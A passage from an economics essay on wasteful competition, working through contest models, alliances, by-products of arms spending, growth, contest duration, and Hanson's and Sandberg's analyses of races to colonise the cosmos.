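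Alliances reduce waste too. If ten equal rivals form two blocs of five and share their winnings peacefully, the arms share falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that stable groups reduce the severity of conflict even when their members later fight over the winnings. They don't expect everyone to join a single group, though, unless groups manage their internal quarrels well.

Rivals are also unlikely to stay equal if a lead is decisive. In the earlier example of two groups fighting over land, the larger group ended up with nearly everything when m was above 1. High waste can last only if something keeps restoring the balance, such as rapid copying of the leader's technology, or if there are many rivals and m is about 1 or lower.

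### Spending that is useful anyway

A warship is of little use in peacetime, but the chips and models that a company buys to stay ahead of its rivals can also be used to design medicines. Whether these benefits should be subtracted from the loss depends on who receives them.

Suppose two rivals have resources of 100 each, with everything at stake and m = 1. Without by-products, each puts 50 into the contest and produces 50. If every unit put into the contest also yields 0.2 units of ordinary output, which the rivals can fight over like the rest, then each unit reduces output by only 0.8, and each rival puts in 62.5. That leaves 37.5 for ordinary production, and the by-products add 12.5. Each rival still ends up with 50, so the by-products don't reduce the waste, just as cheaper weapons did not earlier.

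If the by-products are worth 0.5 per unit, both rivals put everything into the contest and each still ends up with 50. By-products reduce the loss only above that level, because the rivals have nothing left to add to the contest. At 0.8, each ends up with 80.

If the by-products go to outsiders instead, the rivals ignore them and still spend 50 each. At 0.2 per unit spent, outsiders gain 20 in total, which reduces the net loss. An AI company's revenue from a model is a benefit to the company itself, so it encourages the company to race harder. What customers gain beyond the price they pay is a benefit to outsiders. Militaries racing each other could shrink that benefit by keeping the best systems secret.

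### Whether growth helps

If AI made an economy a hundred times larger, the percentage wasted would stay the same in the ratio form but rise in the difference form.

Great wealth would not necessarily make rivals less willing to fight for more. If an extra unit of wealth means little to a rich rival, so does the unit of output that it gives up to buy arms. These two effects cancel out when rivals divide the output according to their arms. Abundance helps more if rivals want different things, because each can then have most of what it wants without a fight.

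Growth also reduces the share of output wasted if the new wealth is hard to seize. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 5 comes from land and minerals that an invader could take. If AI raises the other 95 to 995 and that output stays secure, κ falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent. With two rivals and m = 1, the arms share falls from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent. If the new wealth comes from automated factories that work for any owner, κ rises instead.

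Trade also has mixed effects. It makes rivals richer, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that rivals may arm more heavily when they can trade a resource they also fight over. The extra arms can cost more than the rivals gain from trade.

### One contest or a new one every year

Even when the arms share is high, the total loss depends on how long the contest lasts. The table compares the expected loss in four cases, assuming the rivals' combined resources would yield the same output every year for a million years.

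| What happens | Share of all output lost |
|---|---|
| Rivals spend half their resources on arms every year for ever | 50% |
| They do so until the contest ends, with a 1% chance of this each year | 0.005% |
| They spend everything for ten years, after which one wins for good | 0.001% |
| They spend everything for ten years, with a 1% chance of destroying the future | 1% |

In a single contest for the whole future, the prize is so large that the rivals may spend everything they have. But they cannot spend output they have not yet produced, so they lose at most ten years of output. A 1 per cent chance of ruining the prize is an expected loss about a thousand times as large. The risks of a hurried AI race could therefore matter far more than the money spent on it.

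This comparison weights every year equally. An actor that values each year 3 per cent less than the year before would count the first ten years as about a quarter of the total, so it would see a decade of all-out competition as a very large loss.

For rivals to lose half of everything, the contest must also go on for ever. A final victory or a binding agreement would end it, and even a 1 per cent chance each year that it ends makes the expected loss tiny. Rivals who waste half their resources every year could put ten years' output into a system to enforce an agreement and recover it within twenty years. The danger is a lasting stalemate in which the rivals never trust each other enough to disarm.

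### A race that burns the prize

Ten years of spending is a small loss only if the rivals cannot spend future resources in advance. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a race in which they can. Colonists spread from star to star, and each star belongs to whoever lands first, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Each colony uses local resources to build and launch "seeds", spacecraft that found new colonies.

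Colonists may start with different aims, but those who stop to build something lasting fall behind. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who did whatever kept them moving fastest. On average, only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. If a colony would need a trillion ordinary seeds to get one through, it could do as well with a million seeds that faced half the danger per light-year, so it would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each of them.

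In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier use up whatever supports rapid growth, but they don't collect most of a star's light because that takes too long. He compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". He suggests that such a wave of colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy without our noticing. A survey of 230 nearby stars similar to the sun found nothing collecting even 1 per cent of their light. This result is consistent with his model, but equally consistent with a galaxy in which nobody else exists.

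Hanson does not estimate what share of the cosmos the race would burn, but a simple calculation shows that it depends on how many new colonies each colony founds. Suppose each colony burns everything it has to found k new ones, and the last generation keeps its resources because there is nothing left to reach. If k is 2, each generation is twice as large as the one before, and the race burns half of everything. If k is 1,000, it burns only 0.1%. At Hanson's frontier k is 1, so nearly everything burns except resources that take too long to use. Behind the frontier k is higher, because the number of colonies grows with each generation.

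Sandberg calculates that k could be enormous, because a civilisation could send probes directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. At 96 per cent of the speed of light, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the roughly 10²² stars within reach. Direct launches would also mean few generations of colonists, which leaves less time for selection to favour those who care only about speed.

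Extra fuel soon adds little speed. With perfect engines, a group that uses half its mass to power its probes can send them at 87 per cent of the speed of light. Using 90 per cent of its mass raises that to 99.5 per cent, and using 99 per cent raises it to 99.995 per cent. These diminishing returns alone would not stop a race, because the first to arrive takes everything, as in an all-pay auction. But if each side can see the other's resources, the richer one can beat the poorer to every target, so the poorer has little reason to compete.

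Equal rivals are harder to restrain. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both sides reach that limit, neither can win by going faster. Each side's chance of winning then equals its share of the probes launched, as in the ratio form with m = 1. Sandberg acknowledges that such a contest could absorb any amount of resources. If the rivals launch everything from home, they can use up only their own solar system, a negligible part of the prize. If they repeat the contest at every stop, the loss again depends on how many new systems each old one can reach.

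Rivals may waste more by using resources too early than by racing to get them. Sandberg cites an argument that matter will be far more valuable in the distant future, when a colder universe will allow much more computation with the same energy. Using it too early could reduce its value by a factor of 10³⁰. Suppose the best time to use it is a trillion years away, and a rival might seize it before then. Waiting is better only if the chance of losing the matter is below about 1 in 14 billion a year. Owners who thought the risk was higher would use up their stars early, wasting most of their value without any visible war or arms.

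This fear would disappear if, as Sandberg assumes, nobody could profitably seize a claimed star. Where seizure is profitable, the settlers would need rules that everyone trusts. They could not negotiate these rules after spreading too far apart to enforce them, so Sandberg thinks they should agree on them before they leave. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise expects the outcome to depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.
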